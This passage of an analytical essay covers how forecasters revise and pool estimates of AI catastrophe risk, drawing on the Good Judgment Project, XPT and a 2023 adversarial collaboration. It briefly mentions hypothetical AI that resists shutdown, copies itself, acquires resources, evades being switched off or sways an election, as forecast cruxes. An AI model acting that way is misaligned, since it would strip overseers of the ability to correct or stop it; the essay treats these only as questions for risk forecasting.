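People often leave a forecast unchanged because they are busy or because it still seems good enough. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also returned to questions and re-entered the same number. Those who did this more often were slightly less accurate, which is consistent with some of them being anchored to their earlier answer. The link was weak, and among superforecasters it was not statistically significant. Re-entering the same number is the right response when a forecaster has checked a question and found no news.

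Karvetski (2022), in *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate*, provides evidence that reconsidering a forecast improves its accuracy. He analysed 20,517 forecasts by 2,274 people in a public forecasting challenge in 2021. Because later forecasts benefit from more information, he compared first forecasts with revisions made on the same question on the same day. The revisions had an average Brier score of 0.278, which is 23% lower (better) than the 0.362 for first forecasts. Among people who had recently joined the site, the difference was 40%.

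Better forecasters may be more inclined to revise, so Karvetski also compared people with themselves, using 1,921 cases in which a forecaster revised within 30 days. Forecasts improved most when people revised them on the same day, before much could have happened in the world. Judging by their comments, some had misread the question or made an error on the website, while others had read their fellow forecasters' opinions or done more research. People who noticed a mistake had an obvious reason to come back, so the average forecaster would probably gain less from a compulsory second look. Still, the same-day improvements mean that a forecaster can sometimes make better use of the evidence she already has.

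When organisers repeat a question and show panellists their previous answers, some panellists will stay too close to those answers. Without that reminder, though, noise in the answers can look like revision. Organisers could estimate the anchoring effect by showing previous answers to a random half of the panel and comparing how far the two halves move, on average, in response to major news.

### Percentages and odds

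The answer format also exposes forecasters to particular numbers. This may explain why, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about extinction, answers in odds and in percentages differed by a factor of a million. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% on a percentage scale, because people seldom use lower percentages. The same person may answer "1 in 10 million" when asked for odds, a format she mostly knows from lotteries.

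Changing a small probability by a factor of a million shifts its log odds by 13.8. Justifying a revision that large would take six independent experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If organisers changed a survey's format between waves, the new format could completely hide the effect of any news.

Some of this difference may come from the examples that accompany a question. A person who has just read the odds of dying by lightning has some very small numbers in mind. Researchers could separate the effect of the examples from that of the format by giving some people rare examples in percentages, such as 0.0003%, and others common examples in odds, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If answers followed the examples, the percentage format would matter less than it seems to. Even if the difference were a thousand times smaller among specialists and superforecasters than among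 the public, it would still be a factor of 1,000, far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups on AI extinction.

A response format can raise or lower everyone's forecasts without affecting how they revise them. If answering in odds lowered the earlier and later forecasts by the same factor, the revision would still imply the same likelihood ratio. But coarse formats affect revisions. The most common non-zero changes in the Good Judgment Project were ten and five percentage points, so participants were evidently rounding. Rounding to the nearest five points does little harm to a forecast of 60%, but it makes small risks impossible to express. Phillips and Edwards's finding suggests that logarithmic odds may work better for such risks, though they tested this format with laboratory tasks, not forecasts of rare disasters.

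### A displayed crowd forecast

Many forecasting sites show the crowd's current forecast next to the box where people enter their own. The crowd's forecast can be useful evidence, since other people may know something the forecaster doesn't. In Karvetski's data, reading what others thought was one reason for the same-day revisions, which improved forecasts on average.

How much a forecaster can learn from the crowd's median depends on when the other forecasters last reviewed their forecasts. Suppose she thinks a new experiment justifies 17%, but the median is 2%. If the others have studied the experiment and stayed at 2%, their disagreement is a reason to doubt her reading. If they made their forecasts before it came out, the median contains no information about the experiment. She can't tell from the median alone which is the case. If she settles halfway between the two numbers in log odds,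 she enters 6%, the same forecast she would have made with a weight of 0.5 on the evidence.

This kind of herding can keep a whole panel from revising fully. Suppose nine forecasters are at 2%, all think the news justifies 17%, and revise one at a time. Each enters the forecast halfway, in log odds, between her own view and the median on the screen. The median doesn't change until more than half the panel has revised, so the first five see 2% and enter 6%. The other four then see 6% and enter 10%. The final median is still 6%, even though every member privately thought the answer was 17%.

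Organisers could avoid this by hiding the crowd's median until each forecaster has entered her own forecast. They could also show how many people have revisited the question since the news, which would help her judge how much weight to give the median. Forecasters who know little about a subject lose a good guide when the median is hidden, but organisers can restore it by collecting a private forecast first, then showing the median and allowing a second forecast.

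### Explaining away a failed prediction

Even people with no stake in the answer can make these errors, but experts often have a theory to protect. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in politics and economics how probable various events would be if their own view of the world were correct, and how probable if a rival view were. Dividing one probability by the other gave each expert's own likelihood ratio. After the outcomes were known, he asked the experts how confident they now were in their view.

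Suppose an expert thinks her theory and its rival are equally likely. Her theory gives a 90% chance that a government will fall within five years, and the rival gives 30%. If the government survives, the likelihood ratio is 10% to 70%, or 1 to 7, and her confidence in her theory should drop from 50% to 12.5%. Tetlock found that experts whose predictions failed lowered their confidence much less than their own estimates implied.

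Experts whose predictions had failed defended themselves by saying that the predicted event had almost happened or would still happen, or that something nobody could have foreseen had interfered. They also said that the conditions attached to the prediction had never been met, or that it had been wiser to err in that direction. Some said that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to matter. Experts whose predictions had succeeded showed far less interest in the possibility that they had been lucky.

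Any of these defences may be true, but the expert usually should have allowed for them when she made the forecast. If her theory is compatible with the government's falling in year eight, she shouldn't have given a 90% chance that it would fall within five years. She can keep the theory by admitting that her forecast was overconfident, but she can't defend both. The same applies to an AI sceptic who decides after the Olympiad result that contest mathematics was never a good measure of progress, and to a worried forecaster who says after each uneventful year that the danger is a little further off.

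### Why the two sides in XPT didn't converge

Tetlock also worked on XPT, and the explanation he and his colleagues give for its result resembles his account of the experts. Karger and colleagues write that the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing views and felt freer to do so because the questions were about the distant future. Nobody will check a forecast about 2100 in the forecaster's lifetime, so she doesn't risk the embarrassment that a foolish forecast about next year could soon bring.

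They support this with two findings. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run, but not for the short run, when a forecast could soon be proved wrong. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be, as people tend to do when they mostly mix with people who agree with them.

Both findings have more innocent explanations. A forecaster may honestly believe that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than it was in 2022, and that this will take decades. Her short-run forecasts will then look ordinary and her long-run ones extreme, even if she expects to be scored on all of them. People also commonly assume that others think as they do, even when they have no motive to deceive themselves. Karger and colleagues' explanation should also apply to the sceptics, who had just as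 little to fear from having their forecasts checked in 2100, but both findings concern only the worried forecasters.

Alternatively, both sides may have listened in good faith but given the arguments different weights. For example, one argument is that an AI system will resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. A specialist who has studied this argument for years may give it a likelihood ratio of 5, while a superforecaster who has seen many plausible chains of reasoning fail may give it 1.2. After a long discussion, each may understand the other's reasons without changing their own forecast much.

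The superforecasters had good reason to trust their approach. They had become superforecasters by doing well on questions that mostly ended with no change, and their training had taught them to start with how often similar events had happened. Specialists could reply that nothing similar has happened in this case, so success on those questions doesn't show how far to discount an argument about something new. Honest people could disagree about which kind of experience applies.

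Researchers could test the two explanations by asking both groups, before a safety experiment, how much each possible result should change their forecasts. Forecasters weighing evidence in good faith should stand by their answers once the result is known, even if the two groups answered differently. Anyone who calls the experiment convincing in advance and finds fault with it only when the result goes against them is protecting a view.

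## Near-term evidence and long-run risk estimates

Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress should now raise their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 only if they think faster progress makes one more likely. Such a catastrophe requires a sufficiently powerful AI to exist by then, so faster progress is a reason for anyone who doubted this would happen to raise their estimate. Faster progress may also leave people less time to learn how to control such systems.

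Many forecasters already had little doubt that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study of 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Suppose a forecaster at 90% thinks there is a 0.12% chance that AI will destroy civilisation by 2100, and that the danger is the same whenever powerful AI arrives. Even if a year of very rapid progress made her certain that it would arrive by 2100, her estimate should rise only to 0.13%.

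Timing matters much more to someone who expects the danger to come late. The researchers also asked when AI might do severe harm, which included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. These are the median forecasts for each period:

| | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% |
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% |

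If a sceptic with these forecasts learned that everything would happen a century earlier than she had thought, the 12% would move to before 2100 and her forecast for this century would rise from about 8% to nearly 20%. But a high score on a mathematics test wouldn't show her that the timeline was shorter by a century. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045. The sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software, that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that companies would be slow to adopt even very capable systems. They would need news about those obstacles to change their dates.

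### Two months of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would bring their views closer. Rosenberg and colleagues set it up because critics of XPT, the 2022 tournament, had said its participants hardly engaged with each other. They chose nine superforecasters and two specialists who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in XPT. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped find the 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

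The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

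The median sceptic's risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

Some of this small change had nothing to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of the public and political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to talk about regulation. One of the three went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. This participant had already expected them to take it fairly seriously, so a small update was appropriate. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error.

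Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement this time. Each side could also summarise most of the other's arguments, although a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each step a forecaster adds will make extinction seem less likely if she starts from the sceptics' description, and survival less likely if she starts from the concerned group's. Eight weeks of argument about the individual steps may not change which description seems natural to her.

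### The value of an answer

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be settled soon and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas. They then spent about ten minutes each on 33 questions and about an hour each on four.

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated their value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty a forecaster expects to lose by learning the answer. They measured uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, and their figures match the standard formula for entropy with logarithms to base 10:

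H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

A forecaster's uncertainty is zero when her forecast p is 0% or 100% and highest when it is 50%. The value of a question is her uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty she expects to have after learning the answer.

In one of the researchers' examples, a forecaster puts existential catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, in which case she would go to 28%. Since her expected revision has to be zero, she must go to 15.7% if it doesn't happen. The value of the question is

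H(20%) − [0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%)]
= 0.2173 − [0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887]
= 0.0045

If she could learn for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, she would lose all 0.2173 of her uncertainty. The question is therefore worth about 2% of the most she could learn, which was close to the figures for the concerned group's best questions. At the other extreme, *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code for the study, gives an example of a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and would not change it if a cyberattack killed or injured a hundred people, so the question about that attack has a value of zero for her.

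A question about an improbable event can have a low value of information even if the event would be very alarming. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% sees a 1% chance of a discovery that would raise her estimate to 1%. Asking whether the discovery will happen has less than 2% of the maximum value a question could have for her, because she will probably never make that tenfold revision. The value of information is useful for deciding which questions to put to a panel, but once the discovery has happened, the tenfold increase matters however unlikely it was beforehand. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately and call them red flags.

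### Milestones and demonstrations

Most questions about what AI would be able to do were weak cruxes. Six questions had no value to the median member of either group, including whether AI would write hit apps and published review articles on its own, and whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that America had grown that fast before.

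The table gives the median forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100, depending on what happens by 2030.

| Event | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 23.8% |
| AI writes review articles and hit apps unaided | 0.20% | 0.10% | 21% | 21% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
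| AI deliberately sways a democratic election | 1% | 0.10% | 20% | 20.9% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 0.10% | 17% | 23.4% |

The sceptics would multiply their estimates by ten or more after any of the last three events. They distrusted long theoretical arguments about what AI might want, but they would change their estimates if an AI behaved dangerously or testers showed that it could. Better mathematical ability would not have this effect, since they expected very capable AI in any case and didn't think it would be hostile.

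The question about evaluators was the most useful for reducing disagreement between the two sides. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could do all three things outside the laboratory. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer to some version of this question would reduce disagreement more than the answer to any other question.

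Even so, the result wouldn't bring them much closer. In the pair with the median result, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If the evaluators found these abilities, the estimates would rise to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap. If they found nothing by the deadline, the estimates would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%. With a 22% chance of a positive finding, a compromise between the pair's own forecasts, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%. Most of it would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate after years without a dangerous demonstration.

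Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from XPT would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign that important evidence had come to light. But if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their estimates, they could all take a long time to respond to good evidence.

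A second project gives some support to the distinction between milestones and demonstrations. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then to name an event that would change that estimate and say by how much. They then asked the person to suppose that event had happened and name a later one that would change the estimate further, building a tree of conditional probabilities. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters rate them.

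The highest-rated question, worth 6.3% of the maximum on average, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for more than a year. A question about machines reaching human-level intelligence, among the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, scored only 0.14%. The interview questions due to be settled in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

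One exception was a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, which came third with 1.7%, so at least some raters considered commercial progress relevant. The sample was also tiny, the raters were all sceptical of AI risk, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less.

### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the 2023 questions stay open until the end of 2030, but events have already tested some of the expectations behind them. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by then, and the median concerned participant 10%. By Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, so the answer will probably be yes. This is a large surprise about capability, but by the participants' own figures it should barely change their estimates of long-run risk. The median sceptic would move to 0.12%, and the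 median concerned participant would become slightly less worried.

The question about evaluators is harder to judge. METR's measurements of task length and of the speed of research at Anthropic don't settle it, because they concern useful work, not replication and escape. People may also disagree about what would count. One sceptic objected in 2023 that a model might have all three abilities "only barely". An AI could also copy itself onto rented servers far more easily than it could break into a guarded data centre and run there.

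*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of the study, but the institute doesn't appear to have asked the 22 participants for new forecasts since 2023. Nobody can therefore say whether they have revised their forecasts as they said they would.

Their old answers also don't show how they would change their forecasts if several surprises came together. Considering each event separately, the median sceptic would have raised a 0.1% forecast to 0.2% if AI wrote articles and built hit apps unaided, to 0.2% if AI reached a milestone in robotics, to 0.21% if AI created and deployed new AI software by itself, and to 0.3% if the computing power needed for a leading result fell a hundredfold within a month. Treated as independent evidence, the four events together would take the forecast to about 2.5%. But rapid progress would make all of them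 more probable, so the right answer may be much closer to 0.3%. The institute acknowledges that it didn't ask about combinations, which is a serious gap now that many things are happening at once.

### Stating a revision in advance

A conditional forecast such as "1% if evaluators find these abilities" states in advance how the forecaster will revise their estimate, so others can check whether they do. A study of biological risk shows that this check can be needed soon after the forecast is made.

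The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do this until around 2030 or later, but it had already done so by early 2025.

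An expert who gave those median answers had already accepted that her yearly estimate should be five times as high once the threshold was met. Over five years, a yearly chance of 0.3% adds up to 1.5%, and one of 1.5% adds up to 7.3%. If she had expected the threshold to be met in 2030, its early arrival should have greatly increased her forecast for the next five years.

Her forecast for the rest of the century should barely have changed. She already expected 70 years of higher risk after 2030, and now she expects 75. If the yearly chance stayed at 1.5%, the total by 2100 would be 66% with the threshold met in 2030 and 68% with it met in 2025. No real risk stays constant for so long, so these totals aren't credible forecasts, but they show why the same news can matter a lot for one deadline and very little for another. Meeting the threshold early would raise her forecast for 2100 by more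 if she thought the world would have used the five lost years to prepare.

The experts' median estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% on the assumption that screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory and AI models had better safeguards. An expert who still gives a figure near 0.3% could therefore defend it by showing that both measures are in force. She could also argue that a written test is a poor guide to whether an amateur can make a virus in a laboratory. That may be true, but she knew what the test was when she gave the 1.5% figure, so she should admit that figure was a mistake.

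Such mistakes are probably common, because people find conditional forecasts difficult. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group answered two versions of the question about AI killing large numbers of people. Their median forecast if this happened was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, well above their starting forecast, but 17% after about an hour, which was below it. The wording and the people answering may have differed, but some participants may also have realised that a disaster would frighten governments into acting. A forecaster who changed her mind in this way, but had published only her first answer, would have committed herself to raising her forecast after a disaster when, on further thought, she would have lowered it.

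When a forecast is conditional on an event, forecasters can also consider either the event's effects alone or everything the event would reveal. For example, a US law requiring companies to test AI before releasing it may make AI safer, but its passage may also mean that something frightening has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants considered everything the event would reveal, which is the right approach for someone who wants to know how to revise a forecast if the event occurs. A policymaker deciding whether to pass the law needs an estimate of its effects alone.

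### Worrying before the evidence comes

Carlsmith argues that anyone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now, because the revisions a person expects to make should average out to zero. He suspects that many people accept in the abstract that very powerful AI is coming but feel alarmed only when they see some of it working.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. She says she would raise it to 20% if companies were about to build machines far more intelligent than people and had no reliable way to control them, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of that happening. Together, these two answers imply a forecast of at least 6% today (30% × 20%), even if she saw no risk in any other future. To be consistent, she has to raise her forecast or lower at least one of the other two numbers.

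The usual defence is that powerful AI is no more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. Someone who believes this expects powerful AI but does not expect to be more worried when it arrives, so Carlsmith's argument gives her no reason to change her estimate. The sceptics in the 2023 study held a similar position. They were 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100 but still put the probability of existential catastrophe near 0.1%, and most milestones on the way would have changed their forecasts very little.

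They had some reason to think such evidence was ambiguous. Rosenberg and colleagues asked all 22 participants what they would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimates of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought that growth on that scale would mean AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would mean people must have learned to control it. In the concerned group, six members would be reassured and five would become more worried.

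However, the defence works only for evidence that the forecaster would treat as uninformative, and the sceptics had named some evidence that would change their forecasts. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could replicate and evade shutdown. This was consistent with a forecast of 0.1% because the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

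Faster progress can therefore matter to a sceptic even if she thinks capability is harmless in itself. Suppose events in 2026 persuade her that AI is improving so quickly that the chance of such a finding by 2030 is 25%, as the concerned group thought. If her forecast would still be 1% after the finding and 0.09% without it, then it should be about 0.32% today, more than three times what it was, even before METR publishes anything. She might reply that abilities which arrive so easily will turn out less dangerous than she had imagined, but then she has to lower the 1% as well, and say so before the finding comes.

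Carlsmith's argument applies equally to people who expect to be reassured. If a concerned forecaster thinks that AI will probably show no dangerous abilities through 2030, and that she will then consider the risk much lower, her current forecast should already reflect most of that drop.

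## Pooled forecasts when only some forecasters have revised

Most readers see a pooled forecast of AI risk, not the individual forecasts in it. The pooled forecast can lag behind new evidence even if everyone who considers that evidence revises correctly, because it still includes other people's forecasts from before the evidence appeared. How far it lags depends on how the organisers combine the forecasts and what they do with old ones.

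### Median, mean and geometric mean of odds

Suppose nine people put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The median is 2% and the arithmetic mean is 4.7%. The geometric mean of odds is the ninth root of the product of the nine forecasts' odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. Converted back to a probability, it is 1.7%.

Now suppose a safety test fails and some of the nine triple their forecasts.

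| Who triples their forecast | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| The four highest | 2% | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| The four lowest | 3% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| All nine | 6% | 14.0% | 5.6% |

If the four most worried people triple their forecasts, the median doesn't change, because the person in the middle is still at 2%. Once she triples hers too, the median jumps to 6%. The same weakness may have hidden growing concern behind AI Impacts' unchanging 5% median.

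The mean has a different weakness, which is that it mostly reflects the opinions of the worried members. The four highest forecasts make up 38 of the 41.9 percentage points in the original total, so the mean rises almost as far when only those four forecasters revise as when everybody does, but hardly moves when only the four lowest revise. It would be remarkable if all the sceptics tripled their estimates after reading the same report, yet a reader who saw only the mean would barely notice.

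The geometric mean of odds depends much less on who revises. If any four of the nine forecasters apply a likelihood ratio of 10, the pooled odds rise by a factor of 10 to the power 4/9, or about 2.8. In log odds, this is four ninths of the full revision, because four ninths of the forecasters have revised. This change is a sensible compromise if the other five have studied the evidence and found it worthless, but it is much too small if they haven't seen it.

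The median is slow to reflect new evidence, but it also protects against errors and manipulation. Suppose there has been no news, but the person at 20% enters 90% by accident or to cause alarm. The mean jumps to 12.4%, nearly as high as when four people honestly tripled their forecasts. The median stays at 2%, and the geometric mean of odds rises only to 2.5%. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to tiny numbers. If the person at 0.1% changes her forecast to one in a billion, it falls from 1.7% to 0.4%, and if she enters exactly zero, it falls to zero regardless of the other eight forecasts. This matters for questions like extinction, where people who answer in odds often give tiny numbers.

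For ordinary questions, the median is a reasonable default. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025) pooled the forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions and found that the median did slightly better than the mean, with an average Brier score of 0.143 against 0.147. (On the 0-to-1 scale they used, always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.) But the average forecast on those questions was 44%, so the comparison is weak evidence about pools in which most people are below 5%.

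### How stale forecasts accumulate

On many forecasting sites, a forecast counts until its author replaces it. This works well for a question that closes in two months, but a question about 2100 can stay open for decades, and most people who answer it will eventually stop coming back.

Suppose 20 people a year join such a question, and each makes a single forecast. After five years, 80 of the 100 forecasts are more than a year old. If a major experiment then prompts ten newcomers to answer, they make up only ten of 110 forecasts. If the same experiment had happened in the first year, when there were 20 forecasts, ten newcomers would have made up a third of the pool. It therefore takes more new forecasts to move the pool when a question has been open longer.

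Forecasters who do revisit a question may take a long time to do so. Suppose 100 people all forecast 2% when evidence arrives that justifies 17%. Each month, 5% of those who haven't yet revisited the question do so, and they all revise to 17%.

| Months after the news | Share who have revised | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 2% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
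| 12 | 46% | 2% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 14 | 51% | 17% | 9.7% | 6.2% |
| 24 | 71% | 17% | 12.6% | 9.5% |

The median takes more than a year to move at all. None of the forecasters underreacted, but the mean rises every month, so anyone applying Nordhaus's test would find that each rise predicts another and might wrongly conclude that the forecasters are too cautious.

Repeated surveys have this problem in another form. When an organisation such as the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel, everyone answers at about the same time, so the pooled forecast is up to date when the survey closes, but all the answers then become outdated together. Every forecast in XPT, the 2022 tournament, dates from before ChatGPT. No pooling formula can work out from those forecasts what the participants think in 2026, so the institute would have to ask them again.

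Some sites encourage users to keep their forecasts current. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduces a button that lets users re-enter the same forecast under a new date. Users can also sort their questions by the age of their forecasts, oldest first.

Users can also withdraw a forecast they no longer want to maintain. In an example from Metaculus's FAQ, three people are at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the pooled forecast is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the pooled forecast becomes 50%, halfway between the remaining two. Withdrawals remove stale forecasts, but they can also change the pooled forecast when nobody has changed their mind. To know how the news affected people, a reader would need to see revisions, withdrawals and new forecasters separately.

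### Giving recent forecasts more weight

Organisers can also deal with stale forecasts without waiting for forecasters to revise them. The simplest way is to count only recent forecasts, such as those from the past month or the newest 20%. A date cutoff keeps old forecasts out of the pool but may leave very few on a question that gets little activity. Keeping the newest 20% always leaves some forecasts, but they will all be old if nobody has forecast on the question for a year.

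A less drastic method is to reduce a forecast's weight as newer ones arrive. In the version that Hassoun and colleagues tested, each forecast has 10% less weight than the next newer one, so the newest has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The newest ten forecasts together have about two thirds of the total weight, even when there are hundreds of older ones.

Metaculus uses a gentler decay. Its FAQ describes the main pooled forecast on the site as a median weighted by recency. In the formula that its users quote, Metaculus takes the latest forecast from each person and numbers them from the oldest, which is 1, to the newest. Forecast number n then gets a weight proportional to

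e^√n

To find the weighted median, the site sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until they reach half of the total. The newest 13 forecasters in a panel of 100 have slightly more than half of the weight, as do the newest 43 in a panel of 1,000. In the earlier example, where 5% of the panel revises each month, this weighted median would reach 17% in the third month rather than the fourteenth.

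*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post by a Metaculus employee on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this decay depends on the number of later forecasts, not on elapsed time. If nobody submits a forecast on a question for two years, the weights don't change. The formula therefore helps least on neglected questions and most on popular ones, where people revise often anyway.

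Researchers in the Good Judgment Project found that old forecasts can considerably affect the accuracy of a pooled forecast. They compared forecasts that people entered directly, as on Metaculus, with prices in a prediction market, where people bet on the same events. A market price depends on those willing to trade now, so an opinion from six months ago doesn't hold it back. In two seasons of the tournament, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the directly entered forecasts. But the pooled forecasts of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers reduced the weight of old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and corrected the pool for its usual errors. Because they made all three changes, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the weight of old forecasts. The teams' advantage was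 greatest near the start of long questions. Questions about 2100 are still near their start, though they are far longer than any in the tournament.

### Finding when forecasts changed

If the weight given to older forecasts decays at a fixed rate, it falls too slowly after a major event and too fast in a quiet year, when a forecast from last spring may be as good as one from yesterday. Hassoun and colleagues tried to use the forecasts to estimate when opinion last changed.

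The method weights each forecast by the probability that its author made it after the latest change in the distribution of forecasts. It assumes a one-in-ten chance of a change between any forecast and the next. For each moment when the latest change could have happened, it sorts the forecasts into five equal ranges (0% to 20%, 20% to 40% and so on) and compares the distribution before that moment with the one after it. It then uses Bayes' theorem to turn these comparisons into a probability that the latest change happened at each moment.

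One example is a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. Many people forecast in early August, and the forecasts shifted upwards. In October, forecasts made after the shift had weights between 0.8 and 1, while those made before it had weights below 0.25. When there is no visible shift, the weights simply decay with each new forecast.

The table compares the methods on the 650 Metaculus questions, averaging scores from an early, a middle and a late point in the life of each question. Lower scores are better.

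| How the median weights forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All equally | 0.143 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.143 |
| Each 10% less than the next | 0.151 |
| By the probability that it followed the latest change | 0.137 |

Discarding the oldest 80% of forecasts did not improve the pooled forecast, and steadily reducing the weight of forecasts as they aged made it worse. The questions averaged 893 forecasts each, so giving two thirds of the weight to the newest ten would discard most of what the crowd knew. Estimating when opinion changed improved the score by only about 4%, but this method did better than the plain median on every measure that Hassoun and colleagues used.

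The method would need adapting for AI risk. If a whole panel moved from 2% to 17%, every forecast would still be in the 0% to 20% range, and the method wouldn't detect any change. Defining the ranges in log odds would solve this, but the 4% gain might not carry over.

Statisticians can also model the probability itself as something that drifts over time and treat each forecast as a noisy reading of it. Hassoun and colleagues mention a model of this general kind by Ville Satopää and others, designed for forecasts that people seldom update. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the current estimate is 2%, and its uncertainty, measured as a variance in log odds, is 0.25. Three months pass without any forecasts, and because the true figure may have drifted, the organisers raise this variance to 0.5. Then four people forecast 17%. If each person's forecast has a variance of 2, the average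 of four independent forecasts has a variance of 2/4, also 0.5. The share of the distance that the estimate should move is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

Moving the estimate half of the distance to 17% in log odds raises it from 2% to about 6%. With sixteen new forecasts at 17% instead of four, it would rise to about 11%, because the average of sixteen is more reliable. If the four new forecasts had arrived while the 2% estimate was still recent, they would have raised it only to about 4%.

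This method improves on a fixed cutoff by giving a few new forecasts more weight when the existing estimate is old. But the organisers have to choose values for how quickly the probability drifts and how noisy the forecasts are. On questions that close every few months, they can try different values and keep those that predict best. For a catastrophe by 2100, they would have to borrow values from other questions. The simplified version also assumes that opinion drifts gradually, so it will respond too slowly to a single result that justifies a large, sudden change in the estimate.

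### What fresh forecasts cost

Pooling only recent forecasts leaves fewer to combine, which makes the result noisier. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) describes a trade-off between using recent forecasts and keeping the crowd large enough. Its examples are volunteers' forecasts of political events several weeks or months ahead, and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which covers forecasts up to several years ahead.

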